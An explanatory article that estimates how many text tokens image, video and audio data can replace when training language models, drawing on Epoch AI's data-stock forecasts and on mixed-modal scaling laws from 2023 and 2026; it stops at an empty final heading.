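# How far images, video and audio can replace text in training language models

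## How data forecasts count images, video and audio

Large language models learn by predicting text, and developers have improved them largely by training bigger models on more of it, but the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text usable for training (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limited quantity and quality of data are "already somewhat reducing the gains to scaling pre-training", the long first phase in which a model learns from general data.

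Forecasters who expect training to keep growing often count images, video and audio, as well as text, in the stock of training data. How much further these data would let training grow depends on how much text each token of video or audio can replace.

### Tokens, text loss and the exchange rate

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video or audio. Models take in every modality as tokens, which are patches of the picture for images and slices of sound for audio. Although they share a name, these tokens are not a common measure of data. According to Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), there is "no universal unit" for the size of a dataset, and researchers may count tokens for text models, pictures for image models and clips for video models.

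Researchers track language ability during training by text loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. Lower is better, and perplexity is the same measure on another scale. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for this loss, which the field calls the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the text loss, N the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α determine how much loss a small model adds and how quickly that loss shrinks as N grows; B and β do the same for D. All five constants come from fitting the formula to models of many sizes.

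When text runs out, D stops growing and the last term stays constant, but a developer can still increase N. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with D fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models would yield the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute before the gains level off. Increasing N and D together is more efficient. The best ratio for a given amount of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOP). Compute is therefore about 6 × (D/20) × D, or 0.3 × D², so doubling the data supports four times the compute.

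Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to text, and anyone who adds video to D has to give it a weight. Suppose a model trained on T text tokens and M non-text tokens reaches the same text loss as a model of equal size trained on T + wM tokens of text. Then w is the exchange rate: the number of text tokens that one added non-text token replaces. The formula for a mixed stock follows directly:

effective stock = text + w × non-text tokens

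The added data improve text ability if w is positive and harm it if w is negative. To replace missing text, w times the number of available tokens must also be large relative to the amount missing.

Experiments can reach opposite conclusions about the same data, depending on what the experimenters hold equal. With a matched text budget, both models train on the same text and one also trains on non-text data, which takes extra compute. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Language Modeling* to compare a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on 520 billion text tokens plus 520 billion multimodal ones. With a matched total budget, both models train on the same number of tokens, so every image token replaces a text token.

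Suppose a model has 100 billion text tokens and each image token is worth half a text token (w = 0.5). Adding 100 billion image tokens raises the effective total to 150 billion, while replacing half the text with images lowers it to 50 + 25 = 75 billion. Forecasts about running out of text should use the first comparison, because a developer who has already used all the text can add video without giving any of it up.

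### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI, a research organisation that forecasts AI development, has made the most explicit attempt to add the modalities together. It published the calculation in 2024 as part of an estimate of how large training runs could become by 2030.

The first input is text. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed. Its low estimate was 100 trillion, and its high estimate, which includes private data, was 3,000 trillion. It also assumed that developers would discard four fifths of the data for poor quality and train on the rest five times, which leaves the total unchanged. At 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, using about 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

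Epoch started from an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos with a mean length of 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total, and rounded up to 10 trillion for the whole internet. It estimated a stock of roughly 10 trillion images from a figure of about a trillion pictures taken worldwide each year. The image estimate counts pictures taken, many of which presumably never leave their owners' phones.

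Epoch then counted each image and each second of video as 22 text tokens. Twenty trillion images and seconds of video therefore make 440 trillion tokens, which Epoch reports as roughly 400 trillion. Epoch also counted between 500 billion and a trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't duplicate other material. Current encoders store each second of sound in under 1,500 bits, equivalent to fewer than 100 text tokens, so audio adds less than images and video, about 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

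The figure of 22 comes from work on image compression. One encoder represents a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with 32 tokens, each drawn from a codebook of 2¹¹ entries and so carrying at most 11 bits. A typical text tokenizer has 2¹⁶ entries, or 16 bits per token. Hence 32 × 11/16 = 22. Other evidence in Epoch's appendix gives very different answers:

- A 2020 estimate that a tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels adds the equivalent of two or three words to a description of it supplies the lower bound, 2 tokens.
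- An encoder with 256 tokens and a codebook of 2¹⁸ entries supplies the upper bound, about 290.
- Chameleon-34B, a Meta model that handles text and images together, spends 1,024 tokens on a picture, well outside the range Epoch adopted.

Epoch estimated from the speed of speech that a second of video might contain 2 to 13 tokens' worth of words, and used the image figure as a generous upper limit. It called the whole range "an extremely rough guess".

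All but one of these numbers measure how compactly an encoder can store an image or a second of video, and none measures how much training on it lowers a language model's text loss. A recording of static takes many bits to store but would teach a model nothing about language. An image also doesn't become 47 times more instructive when a developer encodes it with Chameleon's 1,024 tokens instead of 22. If the image is worth 22 text tokens to a language model, then w is 1 with the compact encoder and about 0.02 with Chameleon's. A forecast therefore needs the product of w and the number of tokens, which is how many text tokens a whole image or a whole second of video replaces.

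Epoch AI suggested that non-text data might improve a model's language ability through transfer, in which learning from one modality helps with another, and cited a 2023 result on speech and text in support. But it acknowledged that "research on transfer learning between modalities is scarce" and that it could not be certain such data would be useful. Its summary of its forecasting model mentions "estimates of transfer efficiency" for combining the stocks of data, but its appendix equates them by encoded size.

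### Tripled data and tenfold compute

Setting w to 1 is the most natural reading of Epoch's sum and gives an effective stock of 500 + 440 = 940 trillion tokens. That is 1.88 times the text alone and supports about 3.5 times the compute. Epoch observed that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the gain covers a little under a year of growth.

| Exchange rate w | Effective stock (trillion tokens) | Compute relative to text alone | Extra growth at 4× a year |
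|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 3.5× | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 720 | 2.1× | 6 months |
| 0.1 | 544 | 1.2× | 6 weeks |
| 0 | 500 | 1× | none |

Even on the generous assumption, images and video extend growth at the recent pace by less than a year. The token count per item matters as much as w. If w stays at 1, counting 2 tokens instead of 22 reduces the gain in compute to 1.2 times, and counting 290 raises it to about 160 times.

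Epoch's headline estimate is that other modalities could plausibly triple the data and allow training runs ten times as large, rather than 3.5 times. Those two figures are roughly consistent, since three squared is nine, but they do not follow from 22 tokens per item. They fit a looser remark in the same passage, that images and video "might each contribute as much as text", which would make 500 + 500 + 500 = 1,500 trillion tokens. To reach that total, each image and each second of video would have to count for 50 tokens. Appendix D derives the 22 and the range around it, but does not show how to arrive at 50.

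Adding 100 trillion tokens of audio would bring the stock to 1,040 trillion and the compute to 4.3 times that of text alone, which still does not close the gap. Epoch's final interval, 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, comes from a simulation over ranges of values. One of those ranges extends up to 290, which may have pulled the typical result above the central guess. Epoch does not give this explanation, so 3.5 is the figure its stated inputs support.

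Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, says that how to measure the equivalence of other data to text "is unclear". It adds that multimodal data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more with existing encoding methods. Using the item counts from 2024, a tenfold stock implies about 225 tokens per image or second of video, ten times Epoch AI's earlier central guess.

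Epoch AI added the condition that training on multimodal data would have to bring commensurate improvements in valuable capabilities. It was unsure whether developers would keep scaling this data beyond the near term. In the accompanying summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch expected public text to last until at least 2027. It based its confidence about later years on synthetic data, which models generate, without mentioning video.

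### Arguments for a low exchange rate

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on the forum LessWrong, doubts that other modalities can take over from text. Part of the case concerns demand. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) deals with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Such models use compute more efficiently but need more data, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter where the Chinchilla rule has 20. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which Nesov thought possible in 2028 or 2029, would then call for 1,400 trillion tokens. Epoch's 940 trillion would fall short of that even at w = 1. (Epoch knew that sparse models might exhaust the data sooner and set the matter aside.)

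Nesov expects developers to put the compute that text can no longer absorb to other uses, "such as training on video", and expects further growth in compute to add less capability from then on. In online discussion, Nesov has said that multimodal data contributes less to a model's competence than natural text does, so the return on further scaling falls. If synthetic data does not fill the gap, progress might slow for years, and investment with it, because nobody will pay for ever larger models that are barely more competent. Nesov gives no number for w, but this position implies a w well below 1, based on judgement rather than measurement.

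Another argument is that the internet's video and text overlap heavily in the information they hold. A cookery video and a written recipe teach much the same thing, so a model trained on a thousand recipes gains little from a video of one more. Proponents point out that a trained language model needs surprisingly little image data to learn to interpret images, which suggests that text had already taught it much of what the images contain. But this is evidence that text helps a model learn vision, while the forecasts depend on visual data helping it learn language.

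The 2026 essay *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. It argues that text and images match too poorly for a model to apply what it learns from one to the other. Text is discrete and abstract, while images are continuous and detailed, and a caption such as "a dog playing in a park" leaves out the dog's breed and pose, the light and the layout. The essay claims that nobody has observed transfer from images to text, and that adding vision to a language model often makes its reasoning in text worse.

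That claim is too strong. The deterioration arises in models that learn vision after language, and the essay concedes that some of the loss in these models is forgetting. Tong and colleagues instead trained models from scratch. Their model with added video did slightly better than the text-only model on held-out web text, but somewhat worse on a second collection of writing less similar to the training data.

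### The case for visual data

Tong and colleagues at Meta and New York University, including Yann LeCun, describe text as a "lossy compression of reality". People write down a small part of what they see and mostly leave out what every reader already knows, such as how a cup tips, what lies behind a door, or which of two objects will fall first. A camera records these details too. They argue that good text has nearly run out while the visual world is an endless source of signal, so models should learn physics, geometry and causality directly from visual data.

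The argument is a good reason to train on video, but it supports a high exchange rate only if what a model learns from video helps it predict what people write. Forethought distinguishes data quantity (more of what a model already has) from data coverage (knowledge and skills absent from its dataset), and the case for video is mainly about coverage. Since w measures the effect on text loss, footage adds little if it repeats the content of text, and may add little if it shows things nobody writes about. A high w requires footage that teaches things missing from the text but useful for predicting it, and everyday physical reasoning is the obvious candidate. How much of the 440 trillion tokens fits this description is an empirical question, and the answer can't be inferred from the size of an encoding.

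Video would still have value if w were low. Epoch expected developers to train on images and sound to build assistants that can see a screen or hold a spoken conversation, regardless of the effect on text loss.

### Transcription

Software can also transcribe recorded speech into ordinary text for training a language model, which requires no transfer between modalities. The transcribed words add to the text stock and count as text tokens, with the same doubts about quality and duplication as other text.

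Transcribing speech would add a modest amount of text. Epoch AI gives the example of 30 million podcasts recorded in a year, at ten minutes each and three tokens a second. It printed the result as 2.7 billion tokens, but those figures multiply to 54 billion. An index of 143 million podcast episodes, which Epoch also cites, holds about 350 billion seconds of audio, or roughly a trillion tokens at the same rate. If people talked throughout the internet's 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would come to 30 trillion tokens. That is 6 per cent of Epoch's estimate of the text stock and would support about 12 per cent more compute.

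## The 2023 scaling law for mixed modalities

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues ran more than 250 experiments on how modalities affect one another during training (*Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, 2023). Later papers have kept their two main terms, competition and synergy. Two modalities compete if a model trained on both predicts them worse than separate models would, and they show synergy if it predicts them better.

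### The experiments

The team trained models on seven kinds of data: text, images, captioned images, speech, speech with transcripts, computer code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. Code and molecules count as modalities because the paper defines the term statistically: two datasets are distinct modalities if a model trained on the first has a perplexity more than three times as high on the second as on the first.

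The researchers converted all the data into discrete tokens so that one model could predict the next token in any modality. An image encoder turned each image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and a speech encoder turned each second of speech into 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,000. To fit their formulas, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens, without repeating any document within a run. They reserved a 30-billion-parameter model for a later test.

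The team then chose seven pairs, including speech with text, code with text, and captioned images with text, and drew half the tokens in each mixed run from each modality. The speech came from podcasts, news and other recordings without transcripts, so the text in the speech-and-text runs was unrelated to the recordings. The mixed runs reused the settings of the single-modality runs. The team later found that the best batch size varies from pair to pair, so poor tuning may explain some of the competition they measured.

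### The law for two modalities

The team fitted the Chinchilla formula to each modality j separately, so each L(N, D_j) has its own five constants. The fitted exponents differ widely. The last column below is calculated from β and gives the increase in data that would halve the formula's data term, B/D^β.

| Modality | E | α | β | Increase in data to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.42 | 0.18 | 0.22 | about 23× |
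| Speech | 3.02 | 0.31 | 0.24 | about 18× |
| Code | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | about 9× |
| Images | 2.84 | 0.13 | 0.13 | about 200× |
| Captioned images | 2.47 | 0.12 | 0.11 | about 500× |

The paper calls L a loss, but the numbers only make sense as perplexities, which are exponentials of the loss. For a text model with 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the constants give an L of about 18. Guessing at random among the tokenizer's 65,536 entries would give a loss of only 11.1, the natural logarithm of 65,536. The paper's graphs also show perplexity.

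The law for a pair starts from two modalities that have nothing in common. A model with ample capacity and data should predict each of them as well as a separate model would, so its average L would be the mean of the two single-modality values. If the modalities do share something, learning one should help with the other, and the law subtracts a constant C for this benefit. It then adds two penalties. One represents competition for the model's limited capacity and shrinks as N grows, while the other represents competition during training and shrinks as the data grow:

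L(N, D_i, D_j) = [L(N, D_i) + L(N, D_j)]/2 − C + A/N^α + B/(D_i + D_j)^β

C, A, B, α and β belong to the pair here, and each pair has its own set. (The printed formula attaches the last exponent to D_j alone, apparently a typesetting slip.)

The pair shows synergy when C is larger than the two penalties together. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the boundary the competition barrier. With D for the total number of tokens, it lies where

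C = A/N^α + B/D^β

Both penalties fall towards zero as N and D grow, while C stays the same. If C is positive, a large enough model with enough data will therefore cross the barrier. More data alone may not be enough, because even with unlimited data the model needs more than (A/C)^(1/α) parameters.

The researchers looked for the cheapest crossing by minimising the training compute, 6ND, along the barrier. At the minimum, α times the capacity penalty equals β times the data penalty, which gives

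N = [A(α + β)/(βC)]^(1/α) and D = [B(α + β)/(αC)]^(1/β)

The paper does not print the pairs' constants, so readers cannot recompute these values.

The prediction that competition gives way to synergy follows partly from the form of the equation. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) attributes the barrier to treating synergy as a constant. The experiments determine whether C is positive and how large it is. But with positive penalties, the formula cannot represent a benefit that fades as data become plentiful, which forecasters have reason to worry about. For example, speech might teach a model useful things about language when it has read 25 billion tokens of text, but very little when it has read 100 trillion.

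In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect such fading. They argue that with unlimited text and capacity, other modalities should not change the lowest achievable loss on text, so they leave C out of their own law, which predicts the loss on each modality separately. They would allow a constant for predicting paired data jointly, since a caption makes its picture easier to predict, but the recordings and documents in the 2023 speech and text runs were not paired in this way. C may still describe a real benefit at the sizes tested, but it is a poor basis for extrapolating far beyond them. The single-modality fits are another reason for caution, because the fitted floor for code is 0.16 and no perplexity can be lower than 1.

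### The test on speech and text

For speech and text, the law predicted that a model could cross the barrier with the least compute at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion training tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this with the nearest available design, a model with 30 billion parameters trained on about 50 billion tokens. At each of three sizes (350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters), they trained one model on speech, one on text and one on both. They report that the mixed 30-billion-parameter model crossed the barrier as predicted. This is a success for the law, since its constants were fitted on models with at most 6.7 billion parameters.

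The caption of this test's graph probably gives the plotted ratio inverted. It defines the ratio as the average of the two separate models' L divided by the mixed model's L, and a ratio below 1 counts as success. Under that formula, a ratio below 1 would mean that the mixed model did worse. The inverse ratio agrees with the rest of the caption, the text and the abstract, where the mixed model "significantly outperforms" the separate ones. The paper does not give the final ratio, but the lowest mark on the graph's scale is 0.9, so the improvement was probably not much more than a tenth.

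The paper also uses two different baselines. It defines competition by comparing models trained on "the same number of per-modality tokens", so a mixed model trained on 25 billion tokens each of speech and text should be compared with a speech model and a text model trained on 25 billion tokens each. But the graph compares the models "per timestep", which appears to match total tokens instead. Every training step used a million tokens, so at any step the mixed model had seen half as much text as the text model and half as much speech as the speech model.

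Extrapolated to 30 billion parameters, the fitted laws give an average perplexity of about 11.4 for separate models trained on 25 billion tokens each, and about 10.6 for those trained on 50 billion each. The graph apparently uses the 50-billion-token baseline, which is harder to beat and so makes the result stronger.

The crossing also occurred in a model that was unusually large for its training data. It had 30 billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter, against about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. The predicted crossing takes about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much compute would train a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. According to the law, speech and text would still compete in that model, because no other combination of size and data crosses the barrier with so little compute. Epoch AI's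 estimate of the text stock is 10,000 times the size of the dataset in the test.

### Pairs that contain images

Aghajanyan and colleagues tested only one pair, speech and text, at 30 billion parameters. Images matter more to the forecasts, since images and video make up most of Epoch AI's non-text stock. The team also trained smaller models that combined captioned images with text, with code or with transcribed speech. For the first two pairs, they plotted extrapolated laws and predicted barriers, but they did not state where the barriers lie or train a larger model to check them.

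Images seem to be a harder case. In the single-modality fits, captioned images have the smallest exponents of the seven modalities, so a given increase in model size or data helps least with them.

The training curves also show signs of competition. The average perplexity of a mixed model fell smoothly, but one modality could stop improving for long stretches while the model learned the other. In a speech and text run with 2.7 billion parameters, speech did not improve for about 15,000 steps, or 15 billion tokens. Such pauses were rarer in larger models, as one would expect if the modalities were competing for capacity. In the plotted runs, progress on image tokens was stalled for roughly 25 to 60 per cent of training, and progress on speech tokens for between none and about half of it. However, models also learn images slowly when trained on images alone, so competition may not explain all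 of the difference between images and speech.

None of the seven pairs combined text with uncaptioned images. Judging by the sizes of the datasets with and without captions, about 11 per cent of the tokens in the captioned set are caption text, so a gain on text could come from the captions rather than the images. The study also included no video.

Ma and Narayanan criticise the 2023 study and its successors for never varying the proportion of paired data independently of the amount of each modality. They did so in three small classification tasks. In one, the model received images of four written digits and recordings of four spoken ones, and part of the answer was the sum, modulo 10, of the last written digit and the last spoken digit. The model learned this sum only from examples that contained both image and sound, and it needed thousands of them. Unpaired examples still helped with the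 digits that could be identified from one modality alone.

Ma and Narayanan use "synergy" more narrowly, to mean information that neither modality carries alone. Their tasks also have labelled answers, unlike general text prediction. But their result is a reason not to assume that captioned images and uncaptioned video have the same value per token.

### Whether text itself improved

Let t be the change in text perplexity when a model also trains on speech, and s the change in speech perplexity when it also trains on text. The barrier test measures the average, (t + s)/2, but forecasts about running out of text depend on t. A negative result means that perplexity fell on average, but text perplexity may still have risen if speech perplexity fell by more. The law can't separate the two effects either, because it uses a single C for each pair of modalities. Later laws estimate the effect in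 each direction separately.

Averaging perplexities makes this problem worse for images. At 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the fitted perplexity is about 64 for captioned images and 18 for text. In the average, a 10 per cent improvement on captioned images would offset a rise in text perplexity from 18 to nearly 25.

With speech, by contrast, text makes up about five sixths of the average perplexity, because the fitted laws give roughly 17.6 for text and 3.7 for speech in the 30-billion-parameter test. If text had not improved, speech perplexity would have had to drop by nearly 30 per cent to lower the average by 5 per cent. This makes it more likely that text gained something, provided the researchers computed the mixed model's perplexity for each modality and then averaged the two.

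The paper doesn't say that the researchers averaged perplexity the same way for the mixed model and the separate models. The usual method is to average the loss over all tokens and then take the exponential, which gives the geometric mean of the two perplexities. For 17.6 and 3.7, the geometric mean is about 8, while the ordinary mean is 10.6. If the researchers compared a geometric mean for the mixed model with an ordinary mean for the separate models, the mixed model's perplexity would appear a quarter lower even if it predicted each modality exactly as well as they did. An improvement of a tenth would then be no evidence of synergy.

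One graph shows speech separately, for the speech and text run with 2.7 billion parameters. Perplexity on speech stayed between roughly 5 and 6, whereas the fitted law gives about 3.8 for a speech-only model of that size, so mixing apparently made speech performance worse at that scale. There is no corresponding graph for text, or for either modality at 30 billion parameters.

Aghajanyan and colleagues do not report the text perplexity of the 30-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text, which would have given a rough exchange rate between the two kinds of token. According to the fitted text law, a model of that size reaches a perplexity of about 19.1 when trained on 25 billion text tokens and about 17.6 on 50 billion. The mixed model was trained on 25 billion text tokens and 25 billion speech tokens. A text perplexity of 17.6 would mean that each speech token replaced a whole text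 token (w = 1), while 19.1 would mean that speech contributed nothing (w = 0). Anything higher would mean that speech did harm.

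## Exchange rates implied by later scaling laws

Two scaling laws from 2026 treat text loss separately, so they can be used to calculate how many text tokens a non-text token replaces. They disagree on whether that number is positive or negative. Khandelwal and colleagues find that images reduce the value of the text a model trains on. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a model also trained on some images needs slightly less text to reach the same text loss.

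In an earlier and larger study, Shukor and colleagues (2025) trained 457 image-and-text models. But they fitted their law to an average of the losses on plain text, captions and illustrated web pages, as Brown, Hoang and colleagues point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), so a gain on captions could hide a loss on text. Some of the same researchers then trained similar models on varying proportions of these three kinds of data for *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025). According to Ma and Narayanan, these researchers found that the best proportions stay the same at every scale, which does not give the value of a token.

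### Effective data and effective capacity

Khandelwal and colleagues ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of 0.46 to 8.3 billion parameters, on up to 150 billion tokens of text, images and audio. They kept the Chinchilla formula for each modality but replaced its token and parameter counts with effective ones. For text that the model sees only once, these are

effective text = D × exp(v_image × h_image + v_audio × h_audio)

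effective parameters = N × exp(c × (1 − h_text))

D is the number of text tokens, and each h is a modality's share of all training tokens. A negative v means the other modality interferes with learning from text. A negative c means other data take up capacity the model would have used for text.

The fitted v from images to text is −0.558. Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate it with a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, in which the images cancel about 51 billion text tokens (0.558 × (10/11) × 100 billion). This is a linear approximation, and the exponential gives 49.5 billion. The exchange rate w is therefore about −0.5. In a half-and-half mixture, the text keeps exp(−0.279), or 76 per cent, of its value, so w is −0.24. Each image token reduces the text's value by less in that mixture because the penalty depends on the images' share of the mixture, which can't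 exceed 1.

These rates leave out the lost capacity, which w should include because it compares models of equal size. The fitted c for text is −0.457. The paper omits some of the constants needed to convert this into text tokens, but the conversion is possible for a model with the best balance of size and data. At that balance, the capacity and data terms of the loss are equal because the text exponents α and β are both 0.337. Including both penalties lowers w from −0.5 to about −0.9 in the first example, and from −0.24 to about −0.39 in the half-and-half mixture.

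The fitted v for audio is +0.146, but it is too unstable to support any claim of benefit. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law on random subsets of the runs, v averaged 0.043 with a standard deviation of 0.292, so they call audio "effectively inert". Their capacity term still counts every non-text token against text, whatever its modality. Even with v at zero, an audio token in the first mixture would have a w of about −0.4.

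The sign of the image coefficient is more stable than its size. The coefficient averaged −0.635 across refits that each left out one model size, with a standard deviation of 0.245, but was −0.037 in a fit to only the two smallest models. Dropping the transfer terms while keeping the capacity terms barely changed the average error and slightly reduced the error on text. The transfer and capacity penalties both grow with the share of non-text data, so their effects are hard to separate in these runs.

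The test on a larger model doesn't help to estimate the image coefficient. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 billion parameters on 185 billion text tokens and 7.5 billion tokens each of images and audio. The law predicted a text loss of 2.487, and the model reached 2.426, an error of 2.5 per cent. But in this mixture the image coefficient can account for no more than about 0.004 of the predicted loss, a fifteenth of the error.

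The order of training also matters, but the law doesn't account for it. The team took an 8.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 100 billion text tokens and trained it further on 10 billion text tokens, 20 billion image tokens and 20 billion audio tokens. Its text loss rose to 2.78, compared with the 2.60 predicted by the law. A developer who used up the text first and then switched mostly to video might therefore lose more than these exchange rates suggest.

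### Repeated images and audio

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how quickly images and audio lose value when a model sees them again. In their law, r passes over the same data are worth

1 + R × (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

passes over fresh data. R is the most that repetition can ever add. It is 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio, so endless repetition of an image collection is worth one extra fresh collection of the same size. The second pass over images is worth 63 per cent of a fresh one, the third 23 per cent and the fifth 3 per cent. Audio fades more slowly, with the third pass worth 43 per cent and the fifth 14 per cent.

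This affects how forecasters should count the stock of images and video. Epoch AI assumed that developers would keep the best fifth of their text and train on it five times. If they did the same with images and video, the five passes would be worth about two, and Epoch AI's 440 trillion tokens would shrink to about 175 trillion.

R, however, describes how well a model learns to predict images and audio, not text. Text loss was practically the same whether a model saw 25 billion different image tokens or the same 5 billion five times. If the models learned something useful about language from images, they should have learned more from five times as many different images. This suggests that the content of the images made little difference to text loss, at least up to 25 billion tokens.

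### Compute needed for equal text loss

Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained every model on 250 billion text tokens, and some also on 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens from captioned pictures and web documents that mix text and pictures.

For each mixture, the researchers traced the lowest text loss that any of the six sizes reached with a given amount of text compute, which is the part of the training compute spent on the text-only data. They then fitted one formula to all the mixtures:

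L = E + (K/C)^β

C is the text compute. E and β are the same for all the mixtures and only K differs, so the ratio of a mixture's K to that of pure text gives the text compute the mixture needs for the same loss, relative to pure text. At 0.1 multimodal tokens per text token the ratio is 0.952, so the mixture needs 4.8 per cent less text compute. But the multimodal tokens also take compute to process, which brings the total to 1.1 × 0.952 = 1.047 times that of pure text. Mixing could therefore help a developer who is short of text, but not one who is short of compute.

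The paper does not express the saving in tokens, so the last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Text compute for equal loss | Total compute for equal loss | Text tokens saved per multimodal token, if the model also shrinks | The same, if model size stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.8% | +4.7% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −8.5% | +9.8% | 0.16 | 0.46 |
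| 0.3 | −10.1% | +16.9% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The fourth column uses the paper's finding that the best number of text tokens grows roughly as compute to the power 0.35. In the first row, 0.952^0.35 is 0.983, so the model needs 1.7 per cent less text. It is trained on multimodal tokens equal to 9.8 per cent of the original text, so each one replaces 1.7/9.8, or 0.17, text tokens. The rest of the compute saving comes from using a smaller model, which shrinks by 3 per cent in the first row and 7 per cent in the last.

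The final column is closer to w. If the model doesn't shrink, the whole saving comes from using less text. Near the best size, changing the model's size by a few per cent hardly affects the loss, so the text should fall by nearly the full 4.8, 8.5 or 10.1 per cent. This assumes that mixed and text-only models have about the same best size for a given text compute. Wu and colleagues warn that their rule does not guarantee the same loss at a fixed model size or with a fixed amount of text, since reaching the fitted minimum may require dividing the compute differently. The rates of 0.37 to 0.50 are therefore less certain than the compute figures they come from.

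Those figures are sensitive to small errors. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a follow-up with the same lead authors, fits a β of 0.198, so a 10 per cent saving in compute corresponds to a reduction of only about 2 per cent in the part of the loss above E. The exchange rate also falls as the multimodal share rises, and the experiments stop at 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, while Epoch AI's stock has nearly 0.9.

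### Why the signs differ

At 0.3 non-text tokens per text token, the image coefficient of Khandelwal and colleagues gives a w of −0.40 before any loss of capacity, while the figures of Wu and colleagues give between +0.13 and +0.37. The two teams used different data, models and measures, any of which might explain the gap.

How much multimodal data appears to harm text performance depends heavily on how the training budget is set. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on a fixed 28 billion tokens, and performance on text got worse as captioned images displaced text. When Brown and colleagues compared models at equal compute, the text-only ones led the multimodal ones by 0.5 to 3.9 points on an average of language tests. When they compared models trained on equal amounts of text, the gap averaged 0.1 points for models with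 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6 points for those with 4 billion, so most of the apparent harm came from the missing text.

But both of the 2026 laws count text tokens separately, so displaced text should not produce a negative v if the formula is right. It could still do so indirectly if the value of text is estimated wrongly, because in most of the image runs by Khandelwal and colleagues, text fell from 95 to 75 billion tokens as images rose from 5 to 25 billion. They also trained models on 100 billion text tokens, with and without another 50 billion tokens of images and audio. Comparing these models' text losses would be a cleaner test, but the paper does not list them side by side.

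A more convincing explanation for the negative sign is that these models had to produce images as well as read them. Khandelwal and colleagues turned images into discrete tokens from a vocabulary of about 131,000 and put the caption before the image in half of the image data. Wu and colleagues fed in image patches as continuous values and trained the model to predict only text. Brown and colleagues did the same and found almost no harm with equal amounts of text.

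Khandelwal and colleagues provide some further evidence. When they refitted the effect of text on images separately for two tasks, text helped with describing pictures (+0.400) and interfered with generating them (−0.716). However, they did not separate the effect of images on text by task. A direct test would be to train two models on identical data and have only one predict the image tokens.

The positive exchange rate that Wu and colleagues found may come from text in the multimodal data. Their 75 billion multimodal tokens include captions and the text of web documents, which the model also learned to predict. If a multimodal token replaces 0.37 to 0.50 text tokens, ordinary prose would account for the entire saving if it made up 37% to 50% of the multimodal data, but the paper doesn't state the fraction. In the follow-up, replacing every image with blank padding hardly changed the loss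 on text, so the images are probably not the source of the saving.

Models trained with blank images still took more steps than the text-only model, and the more frequent updates might lower the loss a little by themselves. Each step used about 8 million tokens of all kinds, so a model with 75 billion extra tokens took about 39,000 steps to get through the same 250 billion text tokens, compared with 30,000 for the text-only model.

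The choice of loss probably matters least. Khandelwal and colleagues measured loss on held-out data, while Wu and colleagues used a smoothed average of the training loss. Their models saw each token roughly once, so almost every training batch was new to them and worked much like held-out text.

### Paired and unpaired data

Neither law distinguishes captioned pictures from uncaptioned ones, although most video has no text that describes it closely. In Ma and Narayanan's law, pairing matters only for information that emerges from two modalities together. A model can still learn from unpaired data in either modality whatever information both contain.

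Images could then replace missing text only where the two overlap. In the task with written and spoken digits, adding 24,000 unpaired pictures or recordings to a set of 8,000 examples reduced the loss from 1.26 to 1.10. The same proportional addition to a set of 32,000 barely changed the loss, because the model had already learned most of what it could from a single modality. The constant C in the 2023 law cannot represent this fading benefit.

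Pairing did little to improve predictions from one modality alone. When Ma and Narayanan hid the irrelevant modality during testing, a higher proportion of pairs did not affect predictions of digits that only one modality carried, and slightly worsened predictions of the digit that both carried. They suggest that the model had learned to rely on seeing and hearing that digit at once. Predicting text without a picture is similar, so captions may help a text model more through their words than through their link to an image. However, Ma and Narayanan did not measure text loss.

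### Adding images or repeating text

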